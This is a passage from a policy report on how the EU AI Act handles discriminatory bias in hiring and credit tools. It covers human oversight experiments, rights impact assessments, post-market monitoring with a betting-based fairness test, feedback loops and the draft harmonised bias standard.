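The largest experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more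 if the applicants they chose did well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use sex or nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that did. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both groups that saw recommendations which kind of model they had, and warned the generic model's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

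The warning did not help much. Professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic model favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Those using the fair model showed no preference for women, but the bias by nationality remained. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

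Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. A biased recommendation can still shift the overall result when people reject it almost as often as they accept it. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

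The experiment used professionals in two countries, but the task was artificial and the average payment was about €5. The professionals also saw only the facts that the model had, apart from its reasoning, so they had little basis for correcting it. A recruiter who can phone an applicant may do better.

A University of Washington experiment also used simulated AI recommendations. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices followed the bias in the recommendations.

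*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more hopeful results for recruiters. It measures fairness between men and women with a ratio on which higher values are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without AI. Results were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then continued with their own search. The recruiters corrected part of the bias, perhaps because they could find candidates the system had not suggested.

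That possibility matters for the CV tool, which selects 422 of the 1,000 applicants in the test. If recruiters read only those 422 CVs, they can remove unqualified people but cannot reinstate any of the 92 qualified applicants the tool rejected. Amsterdam's arrangement was better in this respect, since staff checked the people the model had put at a disadvantage. But an employee who clears wrongly flagged women one at a time does not see that the model flags women too often, so someone also has to count the flags across cases.

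### What deployers must produce

Deployers who control the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. An employer that uses a tool to screen CVs cannot ensure that its applicants are representative, but it can compare them with the people in the provider's test, check that the tool reads the CV formats and languages it receives, and record the cut-off. If the provider tested the tool on experienced engineers and the employer is hiring trainees, the employer should ask for another test.

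A useful file would name the people responsible for human oversight and describe their training, the decisions they review and their authority to overrule the system. A record of how often they overrule it for each group would be stronger evidence than a statement that a human makes the final decision.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most uses in Annex III, as well as banks that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life or health cover. A private employer that buys the CV tool does not have to write one. The assessment must describe:

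- how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer completes the fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, updates it if the facts change and notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment, with an explanatory notice (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The questions follow the list in Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems.

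A separate note for EU-funded researchers, which is not official guidance, suggests how to assess risks to rights. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair. They do not average the ratings, so good data protection cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. According to the note, data protection assessments also tend to neglect other rights in practice.

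### Would these duties have caught Amsterdam's problem?

Checking Smart Check's input data would probably not have revealed the bias before the pilot. That data came from the city's own records and applications, and nothing suggests that faulty inputs caused the bias. The mismatch between past investigations and ordinary applicants was in the training data, which Article 10 covers. A careful examination under that article should have shown the city that the model would flag too many people, but it would not have shown which groups would suffer.

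The city had also arranged human checks and carried out a human rights assessment. An assessment under Article 27 would have covered much of the same ground, when the best available figures showed a fair model. The city could have named women as a group at risk, because it knew that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men. But Article 27 does not require deployers to measure results for each group, and the city could have relied on its tests and described the risk as low.

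The assessment could have been more useful for deciding in advance when to stop. In the part on what to do if risks materialise, a deployer could commit to suspending the system if, after a stated number of applications, the share of wrongful flags differs between men and women by more than a stated tolerance. Amsterdam's team would then have had to explain why its own limit no longer applied when arguing for another year of refinement. The Act does not require deployers to set such a specific limit.

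## Monitoring for bias after launch

Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias in Smart Check because it kept counting wrongful flags during the pilot. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems for as long as customers use them. The article does not mention bias, so lawyers have to infer from other provisions whether a provider must keep comparing a system's results across groups.

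### Does Article 72 cover bias?

The text of Article 72 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Articles 8 to 15. The argument that this includes bias runs as follows:

1. Monitoring must reveal whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15.
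2. One of these, Article 9, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them, with the help of monitoring data.
3. Discrimination is such a risk, and in a hiring tool it is foreseeable.
4. A provider cannot tell whether the risk has grown unless it compares results between groups.
5. The provider therefore has to compare them.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Article 72 requires only "relevant" data and a system proportionate to the risks, and it refers to data that deployers "may" provide. A provider could argue that reading applicants' complaints is proportionate, and that it has received none about discrimination. But rejected applicants seldom know how the tool treated other people, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the tool is fair.

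The other articles add little. Article 10 concerns the data used to develop a system, and those data stay the same if the provider never retrains it. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy over the system's life, but overall accuracy can remain steady while results for women get worse. Recital 155, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not mention bias either. It explains that monitoring helps providers correct systems in time, especially systems that continue to learn.

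Deman concludes that the Act has a gap for "emergent bias", which arises only once a system is in use. But her analysis focuses on Articles 9, 10, 14, 15 and 86, and Article 72 is the provision best suited to fill that gap. The argument above seems right for a tool that ranks job applicants, because discrimination is the most obvious harm it can do, but it is weaker for a system with only a remote link to discrimination. Even where Article 72 covers bias, it doesn't prescribe a metric, a list of groups or a testing frequency.

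### The monitoring plan

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The 2024 Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of required elements. The Digital Omnibus replaced the implementing act with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission had proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give companies more flexibility.

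A binding list could have required every provider to state how it would monitor differences between groups. Guidance can only recommend this, although an authority may well ask a provider that ignores it to explain why. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their duties.

Before launch, a useful plan for the CV-screening tool would specify the groups and metrics, the data source, the statistical test, the result that triggers an alarm, and the person who must then act.

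Sources disagree on when providers' duties after launch begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for monitoring and incident reporting by providers of AI in regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, starts the reporting duty on the same dates as the other high-risk requirements. The bank's reading is more convincing, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply before those dates.

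### Logs and reports from deployers

Most of the data come from the employers, banks and public bodies that use the system. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to make monitoring possible, but it lists minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification. A CV-screening tool's log might therefore record little more than when the tool ran. To support bias monitoring, the log would also have to include the tool's version, the job, the cut-off, the score, the decision and whether a recruiter overruled it, along with a code that lets the employer add the applicant's sex and later performance.

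Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for hiring. If an employer assesses new staff after a year and has already deleted the logs, nobody can connect a person's performance with the score the system gave them.

Deployers have three reporting duties under Article 26(5):

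- They monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider.
- If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If they identify a serious incident, they immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

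The first duty depends largely on the instructions. If they only tell an employer to check that the tool is running and accepts PDF files, an employer that does so has probably done enough. A provider that wants monthly counts of the men and women selected should ask for them in the instructions and in the contract. Banks can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, which might not require them to compare groups.

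Article 4a bans the transfer of data on ethnicity and disability, so the deployer can send only counts, which are enough for most of the tests below.

### When bias becomes a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. The definition in Article 3(49) includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The other listed harms, such as damage to health or property, must be serious, but the Act does not use that word for infringements of rights. On a literal reading, a single case of discrimination would therefore be reportable.

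The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) rejects that reading. It limits the duty to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", so that minor cases do not overwhelm the authorities. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods. The consultation on the draft closed in November 2025, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft after the Omnibus.

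The draft doesn't define "large scale". In the maternity leave example, about 20 women among 1,000 applicants lost an interview because of the tool. One employer might not consider that large. If 200 employers use the same tool on similar numbers of applicants, about 4,000 women lose an interview, but only the provider can add up the cases.

The examples also involve exclusion, which fits some kinds of bias better than others. A tool that selects 45% of men and 38% of women excludes neither group. Whether it infringes the law depends partly on each employer's justification, which the provider may not know. A provider that waits for a court to decide will miss the deadline by years.

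A third difficulty is that the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as documented. If the CV tool has penalised career breaks since its launch, and the provider has documented this, the provider could argue that nothing has deviated or failed. The draft's examples suggest otherwise, because they describe discriminatory results without mentioning whether the system worked as designed. The final guidance should settle this, since otherwise a provider could avoid reporting a bias by documenting it.

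The time limits are short:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the provider about a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| Report an infringement of fundamental rights | Provider | 15 days after becoming aware at the latest |
| Report a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | Provider | 2 days after becoming aware at the latest |
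| Take appropriate measures | Authority | 7 days after the notification |

A widespread infringement harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example when one company commits the same unlawful practice in at least three of them at once. A CV tool sold across Europe could easily meet this definition. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Under the draft, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the provider does not answer the deployer within 24 hours.

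The authority must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies. This may be the most valuable part of the procedure, because an equality body can help victims bring a claim but has few other ways of learning that those victims exist.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

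This gives providers a reason to write precise limits. A provider could document that the CV tool updates itself monthly on new applications, and that an update goes live only if the true positive rates for men and women on a fixed test set stay within the tolerance. An update inside those limits needs no new assessment. A statement that "the model may improve over time" would give an authority little to check, and should not count as determining a change in advance.

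The rule does not cover drift, where the system stays the same but its applicants change, and only monitoring can catch this. Correcting a bias changes the system and may require a new assessment, so it makes sense to plan likely corrections before launch. The European Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification and post-market monitoring.

### What an employer can observe

In the pre-launch test, the provider knew which of the 1,000 applicants were qualified. An employer that uses the tool does not.

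| Measure | When the employer knows it |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | As soon as the tool has processed the applications |
| Precision | After interviews, or after months in the job |
| True positive rate | Never, without extra data on rejected applicants |
| False positive rate | Never, without extra data on rejected applicants |

Researchers call the lack of outcome data for rejected people the selective labels problem. In the test, the tool rejected 92 qualified people. In real use, there would be no outcome data to show that they were qualified.

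Suppose that after an update, the tool selects 96 of the 160 qualified women instead of 128, and 18 of the 240 unqualified women instead of 24. The true positive rate for women has fallen from 80% to 60%, but precision is still 84.2%, because 96 of the 114 selected women are qualified. An employer that only asks its managers whether the women they interview are qualified will not detect the drop.

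The selection rate does fall, from 38% to 28.5%. It would fall by the same amount if the tool had not changed but the share of qualified women among the applicants had fallen from 40% to about 26%. In that case, though, precision would also fall, to about 74%. Tracking both the selection rate and precision therefore gives a clue to the cause, but it can't settle the question, because the applicants and the tool may change at the same time.

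Results can also arrive after the tool has changed. If the provider updates it every three months and employers judge new staff after a year, the figures always come from a version no longer in use. The delay is longer for loans, where defaults may take several years to appear.

### Finding out about rejected applicants

The most reliable remedy is to accept a few rejected cases at random. The CV tool rejects 330 men and 248 women out of 1,000 applicants. If the employer interviews a random 10% of those rejected, it adds 58 interviews to the existing 422, an increase of 14%. About nine of the 58 people will be qualified.

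Each person in the random sample represents ten rejected applicants. If 3 of the 25 women in the sample are qualified, the employer can estimate that the tool missed about 30 qualified women. At first, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10 to 74 missed women, so the true positive rate could be between 63% and 93%. If the employer receives 1,000 similar applications every month, the interval for the true positive rate narrows to about 75% to 85% after a year.

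The downside of accepting people the system would normally reject depends on the field. An unnecessary interview takes an hour of everyone's time, but a bank that lends to these applicants will lose money, and those who default may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. In fraud detection, outcomes are missing for the people the system did not flag, and learning about them requires random checks like DUO's.

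An employer can save money by sampling only applicants just below the cut-off, but it will then miss qualified people whom the tool scored very low. It can also ask an assessor to reread a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores. Almost any employer can afford this, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out of a monitoring plan. Rereading a CV provides weaker evidence than an interview because the assessor may share the prejudices in the training data.

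### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

An employer could run an ordinary significance test on each month's selection rates. As with tests of many groups, the false alarms add up. For a perfectly fair tool tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Over three years it is 84%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously.

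If a provider tests a fair tool for bias every month and never stops, the tool will eventually fail a test by chance. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest month's, delays this but does not prevent it. A stricter limit for each test works if the provider knows how many tests it will run, but monitoring has no fixed end.

### A test by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check after every decision without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The test is based on an imaginary bettor who suspects that a system is unfair and bets on its next results. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of unfairness.

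For the CV tool, the monitor could work like this:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing any results, stake 0.14 of the current wealth on the tool favouring the man in the next pair.
3. Take the next man and the next woman whose applications the tool has processed.
4. If the tool selected only the man, multiply the wealth by 1.14. If it selected only the woman, multiply by 0.86. If it selected both or neither, leave the wealth unchanged.
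5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise go back to step 2.

As a formula, with 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + 0.14 × (man's result − woman's result))

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, gains and losses balance and the expected wealth stays at 1. If many bettors each monitored a different fair tool and stopped at 20, at most one in twenty could reach 20, because otherwise their average wealth would exceed 1. The chance that a fair tool *ever* causes an alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. For a 1% risk, the alarm level would be 100.

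Now suppose the tool selects 45% of men and 38% of women. It selects only the man in 0.45 × 0.62 = 27.9% of pairs and only the woman in 0.38 × 0.55 = 20.9%. The average growth in the logarithm of the wealth is:

0.279 × ln 1.14 + 0.209 × ln 0.86 = 0.00504 per pair

The alarm comes when the logarithm of the wealth has grown by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 600 pairs on average. In 600 typical pairs, the tool selects only the man 167 times and only the woman 125 times, so the wealth grows by a factor of 1.14¹⁶⁷ × 0.86¹²⁵, or about 21.

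The actual time varies widely. In about one case in ten, the monitor needs fewer than 200 pairs, and in another one in ten it needs about 1,200 or more. An employer with 400 female applicants a month would typically wait between two weeks and three months.

The betting test allows results to be checked at any time, but this makes it less likely to detect a gap with a given amount of data. A single one-sided significance test planned for about 600 pairs would detect this gap 80% of the time, while the betting test would have raised an alarm by then only about 65% of the time. The ordinary significance test is therefore better for a one-off test before launch.

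### Choosing the stake

A stake of 0.14 is close to ideal for a gap of 7 percentage points, but a provider does not know the gap in advance. If the tool selects 45% of men and 42% of women, a bettor who stakes 0.14 slowly loses money and may never detect the gap. With a stake of 0.06, she would detect it after about 3,300 pairs. If the tool favours women, a bet on men loses money over time.

Chugg and colleagues solve this by recalculating the stake after each pair, based on the results so far. The stake starts at zero and can reach at most one half in either direction. After a run of pairs that favour women, the bettor bets on women. The test remains valid because each stake depends only on past results.

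A fixed stake also makes the monitor slower to detect bias the longer the tool has been fair. Suppose the tool selects 45% of both groups for the first 600 pairs. The bettor's wealth will typically shrink to about 0.05. If the rate for women then drops to 38%, the bettor first has to recover these losses, so the alarm comes after about 1,200 further pairs instead of 600. After several fair years, the monitor would be practically unable to detect such a drop. Adaptive stakes reduce the problem because they stay small while the tool is fair. A provider can also start a fresh bet at regular intervals, as long as it divides the 5% risk among the bets.

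The method can also allow for a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the bettor subtracts 0.05 from the difference between the man's and the woman's result before each bet, and profits only if the gap is larger than 5 points. The tool's gap of 7 points exceeds the tolerance by only 2, so detecting it takes about 7,000 pairs. A provider that uses a tolerance therefore has to accept slow detection of gaps just above it, or combine data from many employers.

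Monitoring all employers together can hide a problem at one of them, but monitoring each one separately produces more false alarms. With 200 employers and an alarm level of 20, up to ten monitors may raise an alarm even though the system is fair. Raising the level to 4,000 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, but detecting the 7-point gap at one employer then takes about 1,650 pairs on average instead of about 600. A sensible provider would run one monitor on the combined data and a stricter one for each employer.

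The same approach works with the random sample of rejected applicants. Chugg and colleagues' method allows the auditor to observe some people more often than others, as long as the analysis accounts for each person's probability of being observed. An employer that interviews every selected applicant and one in ten of those it rejects knows these probabilities exactly, so it could monitor true positive rates too.

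The evidence comes from experiments on three standard data sets, covering credit defaults, the US census and insurance. In some of them, the model was retrained partway through. The results show that the mathematics works on realistic data, but they are weaker evidence that it works with messy records, missing information on sex, or employers that send their figures late.

Other runtime monitors estimate the gap instead of raising an alarm. Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria has built monitors that update the estimate and its margin of error after every decision. Each update took less than a millisecond in their experiments on simulated lending and college admissions. An employer might find "the gap is between 3 and 11 points" more useful than a wealth of 14. The group's later "fairness shields" change individual decisions to keep the gap within a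 limit. Using them for hiring in the EU carries the same legal risk as setting separate thresholds for men and women.

### Feedback loops

Some systems influence the data they later learn from. Suppose the provider retrains the CV tool every year on the employer's records, which mark as unsuitable everyone the tool rejected. Men and women are equally well qualified, and the first records are fair. But a flaw in the tool makes a qualified woman 5% less likely to be selected than the records justify. Each new version treats the previous year's results as correct and adds another 5% penalty.

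| Year | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Gap | Change for women since last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76.0% | 4.0 points | – |
| 2 | 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points | −3.8 points |
| 3 | 80% | 68.6% | 11.4 points | −3.6 points |
| 4 | 80% | 65.2% | 14.8 points | −3.4 points |
| 5 | 80% | 61.9% | 18.1 points | −3.3 points |

A provider with a tolerance of 5 points would pass the first version. If it compared each later version only with the one before, it would pass those too, because no single change exceeds 4 points. It has to compare women with men every year, or compare every version with the one it tested at launch. It also needs labels that the tool did not produce, because the employer's records repeat the earlier versions' mistakes and would make each version look nearly fair.

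For systems that continue to learn after launch, Article 15(4) requires providers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops and to take measures against any that remain. One such measure is to accept some applicants at random, which adds records of people the tool would have rejected. Leaving out the labels of rejected applicants also helps, though the tool then learns only from the kind of people it already accepts.

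The wording fits a tool that updates itself continuously. It is less clear whether a tool "continues to learn" if the provider freezes each version and releases a new one every year, as in the example, though the loop is just as harmful. A provider that reads the wording as excluding such a tool would still have to examine each year's training data for bias under Article 10.

### What an alarm should trigger

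An alarm from a betting test means the data would be surprising if the tool selected both groups equally. It does not show the cause or prove that anyone broke the law. The provider can also set a lower warning level, such as a wealth of 5. A fair tool has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching that level, so a warning could prompt someone to check the records without stopping the system.

After a full alarm, the provider could take these steps:

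1. **Preserve the evidence.** Keep a copy of the current version, its logs and the counts. After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first.
2. **Check the records.** An employer may have entered applications twice or changed how it records sex.
3. **Find where the gap arises.** It may come from one employer, one type of job, one cut-off or one version.
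4. **Run the original test again.** If the current version gives different results on the 1,000 test CVs, the tool has changed. If the results are the same, the applicants or the employer's use of the tool probably have.
5. **Limit the harm in the meantime.** The provider can restore an earlier version, or the employer can have recruiters read every CV.
6. **Correct the system and test it on new data.** The monitor then starts again with a wealth of 1.

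At a minimum, Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. A plan that states in advance which result leads to which action makes it harder for the provider to dismiss every alarm as a statistical signal that gives no "reason to consider" the system non-compliant.

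None of these provisions requires anyone to go back to the people the system has already rejected. If the employer has kept its logs, it could identify the women a faulty version rejected and invite them to reapply. Otherwise, the women would have to bring a discrimination claim, usually without knowing that there had been an alarm.

### Monitoring in practice

Published results from continuous bias monitoring are rare, and Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months.

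The most detailed public example of permanent monitoring is Meta's system for housing advertisements in the United States. Meta built it under a settlement with the Justice Department, which had accused the company of showing these advertisements on Facebook unequally to people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The system repeatedly compares the people who have seen an advertisement with all those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery if the two groups differ. In January 2023 the department announced that, by the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements by sex and for 81.0% by estimated ethnicity. An outside company checks whether Meta complies.

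This arrangement sets a metric, numerical limits, a deadline and an independent reviewer, none of which Article 72 specifies. Meta accepted these terms to settle a lawsuit. Its task was also easier than an employer's, because it knows immediately who has seen an advertisement, does not need to know who was qualified, and has enormous numbers of cases. Its figures on ethnicity rest on estimates, which can make a gap look smaller than it is. The provider of a hiring tool with a few hundred applicants a month would need longer to reach any conclusion about bias, and would first have to persuade its customers to send the counts.

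## Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

Meta's settlement set a metric and numerical limits for one company. The AI Act leaves such details largely to technical standards, which private standards bodies write and companies may choose to follow. A *harmonised* standard is one that a European body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. So far the Commission has approved only one for the AI Act, on quality management, and the standard on bias is still a draft.

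### From a legal duty to a checklist

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not explain how. A standard divides such a duty into steps that a provider can complete and record. A provider that claims to follow a standard must meet every requirement, marked by "shall", but may depart from recommendations, marked by "should".

Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The process has five main steps:

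1. The Commission sends a formal request. It made its first for the AI Act in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment, but do not draft or vote.
3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry and vote on the draft. Anyone in a participating country can comment, even without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.
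4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies may vote again.
5. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act and with its request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation creates the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, summarised in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard that covers them. The provider would otherwise have to show that its own method satisfies the Act, but under the presumption an authority that doubts the system has to explain what is wrong.

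### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Suppose the Commission has cited a bias standard, and the provider of the CV-screening tool has followed it and found no unacceptable gap between men and women. An authority then discovers the maternity leave penalty described earlier, with selection rates of 5% for the women affected and 30% for other women. It has several options:

- **Dispute that the provider followed the standard.** The provider may have overlooked an obvious group at risk.
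- **Rely on a requirement outside the standard.** Each harmonised standard has an annex listing the requirements it aims to cover, and the presumption goes no further.
- **Show that the tool breaches the Act anyway.** The authority needs evidence about the tool itself, such as the two selection rates.
- **Act against a compliant system.** Article 82 lets an authority require measures if a system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

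If a standard is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal would affect every provider that relied on the standard, so authorities will probably prefer to challenge individual systems.

The presumption applies only to the AI Act. If a rejected applicant sues an employer for discrimination, the court does not have to presume anything in the employer's favour just because the tool's provider followed a standard.

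### What has been finished

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The four most relevant to fairness had reached these stages by early December 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Draft |
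| prEN 18283 | Bias | Public enquiry opened in October 2026 |

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the first draft of EN 18286 failed its vote, both by number of countries and by population, and attracted 1,288 comments. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the revised version as published in July.

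EN 18286 governs how a company organises its work. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), has chapters on data management, testing, changes to the system, monitoring and serious incidents. It also has an annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without following it. Compliance is therefore evidence that a company has a procedure for testing bias, but not that the CV tool passed a good test.

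A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not create the same presumption. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

The draft on risk management also leaves the provider to set the acceptable level of risk. According to BSI, the British standards body, it requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. DIN, the German standards body, sells copies of the draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft on data sets contains methods for measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct.

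All of this work is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

### The draft standard on bias

DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) contains the official summary of prEN 18283. The draft covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias that results from the algorithm's design. In the context of the AI Act, the summary refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

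Under that wording, a provider whose specification tells the CV tool to deduct points for career breaks could argue that the resulting gap between men and women is not "unwanted". The reference to the Act should defeat this argument, because Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider wants them. The final text would be safer if it stated this explicitly.

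The fullest public account of the contents comes from Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, an article for Tech Policy Press. She reports that providers would have to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
- fix their tolerances for error before testing;
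- record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers more than the six characteristics in the EU's equality directives. It also lists social origin, genetic features, language, political opinion, property and birth, among others, and the list is open-ended. A provider that starts from this list is less likely to forget a group, but it will have no data on most of the characteristics on it.

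Napolitano adds that the tests are set up so that the provider has to show that a system is acceptable, as in the equivalence tests described earlier. For the CV tool, three entries in a bias profile might look like this:

| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool overlooks qualified women | Gap in true positive rates | 5 points | Not shown: the data support only a margin of 7 points |
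| The tool selects too few women | Ratio of selection rates | At least 0.80 | Not shown: the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.96 |
| The tool overlooks qualified disabled applicants | Gap in true positive rates | 5 points | Not shown: no data on disability |

The first result would have passed with a tolerance of 10 points, and nothing in Napolitano's account suggests that the draft limits how wide a tolerance can be.

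The standard requires bias testing of the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends it for the system's real-world outcomes. For providers that follow the standard, the requirement to test outputs would largely settle the disagreement over whether Article 10 extends beyond data.

Outcomes can be unequal even when outputs are equal. Suppose the CV tool recommends 100 men and 100 women from equally large groups of applicants, and recruiters then interview 80 of the men and 50 of the women. There is a practical reason to recommend outcome tests rather than require them, since a provider has no outcomes before launch and its customers hold the data afterwards. Still, Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias in Smart Check only when it used the model on real applicants. A standard could at least require a provider to test outcomes when a pilot or an earlier version has produced the data.

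The Commission will have to decide whether the finished text is precise enough to cite. It told the European Ombudsman that its checklist for reviewing standards includes criteria that the wording should "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and that tests should be reproducible. Two providers could follow the draft, test identical tools on identical CVs, and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different tolerances. Providers must justify each choice, which makes it less arbitrary, but they have a commercial interest in the tool passing.

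### What the draft adds to the international documents

ISO/IEC TR 24027, the international report that supplied the earlier definition of bias, is mainly a reference work. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in it. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), also has a chapter on treating bias at each stage of development. As a technical report, it provides information, not requirements.

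ISO/IEC TS 12791 builds on that report and does set requirements. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to define tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning how far the system gives correct results, before it evaluates the system, and to justify them in writing. If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference, but the difference itself is not a failure. The people who helped set the criteria must also say whether they are satisfied with how the system works.

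TS 12791 is quite demanding about labels. It warns organisations not to assume that human labelling is high quality, and asks them to consider, where appropriate, how labels that stand in for something unobservable can cause harm. An organisation that took this advice seriously would have questioned using cost as a measure of health needs.

| | TR 24027 | TS 12791 | Draft prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
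| Purpose | Explains terms, metrics and treatments | Sets requirements for treating bias | Sets requirements for assessing and treating bias under the AI Act |
| Groups | No required list | Those that bias could harm, including combined groups | Groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the Charter |
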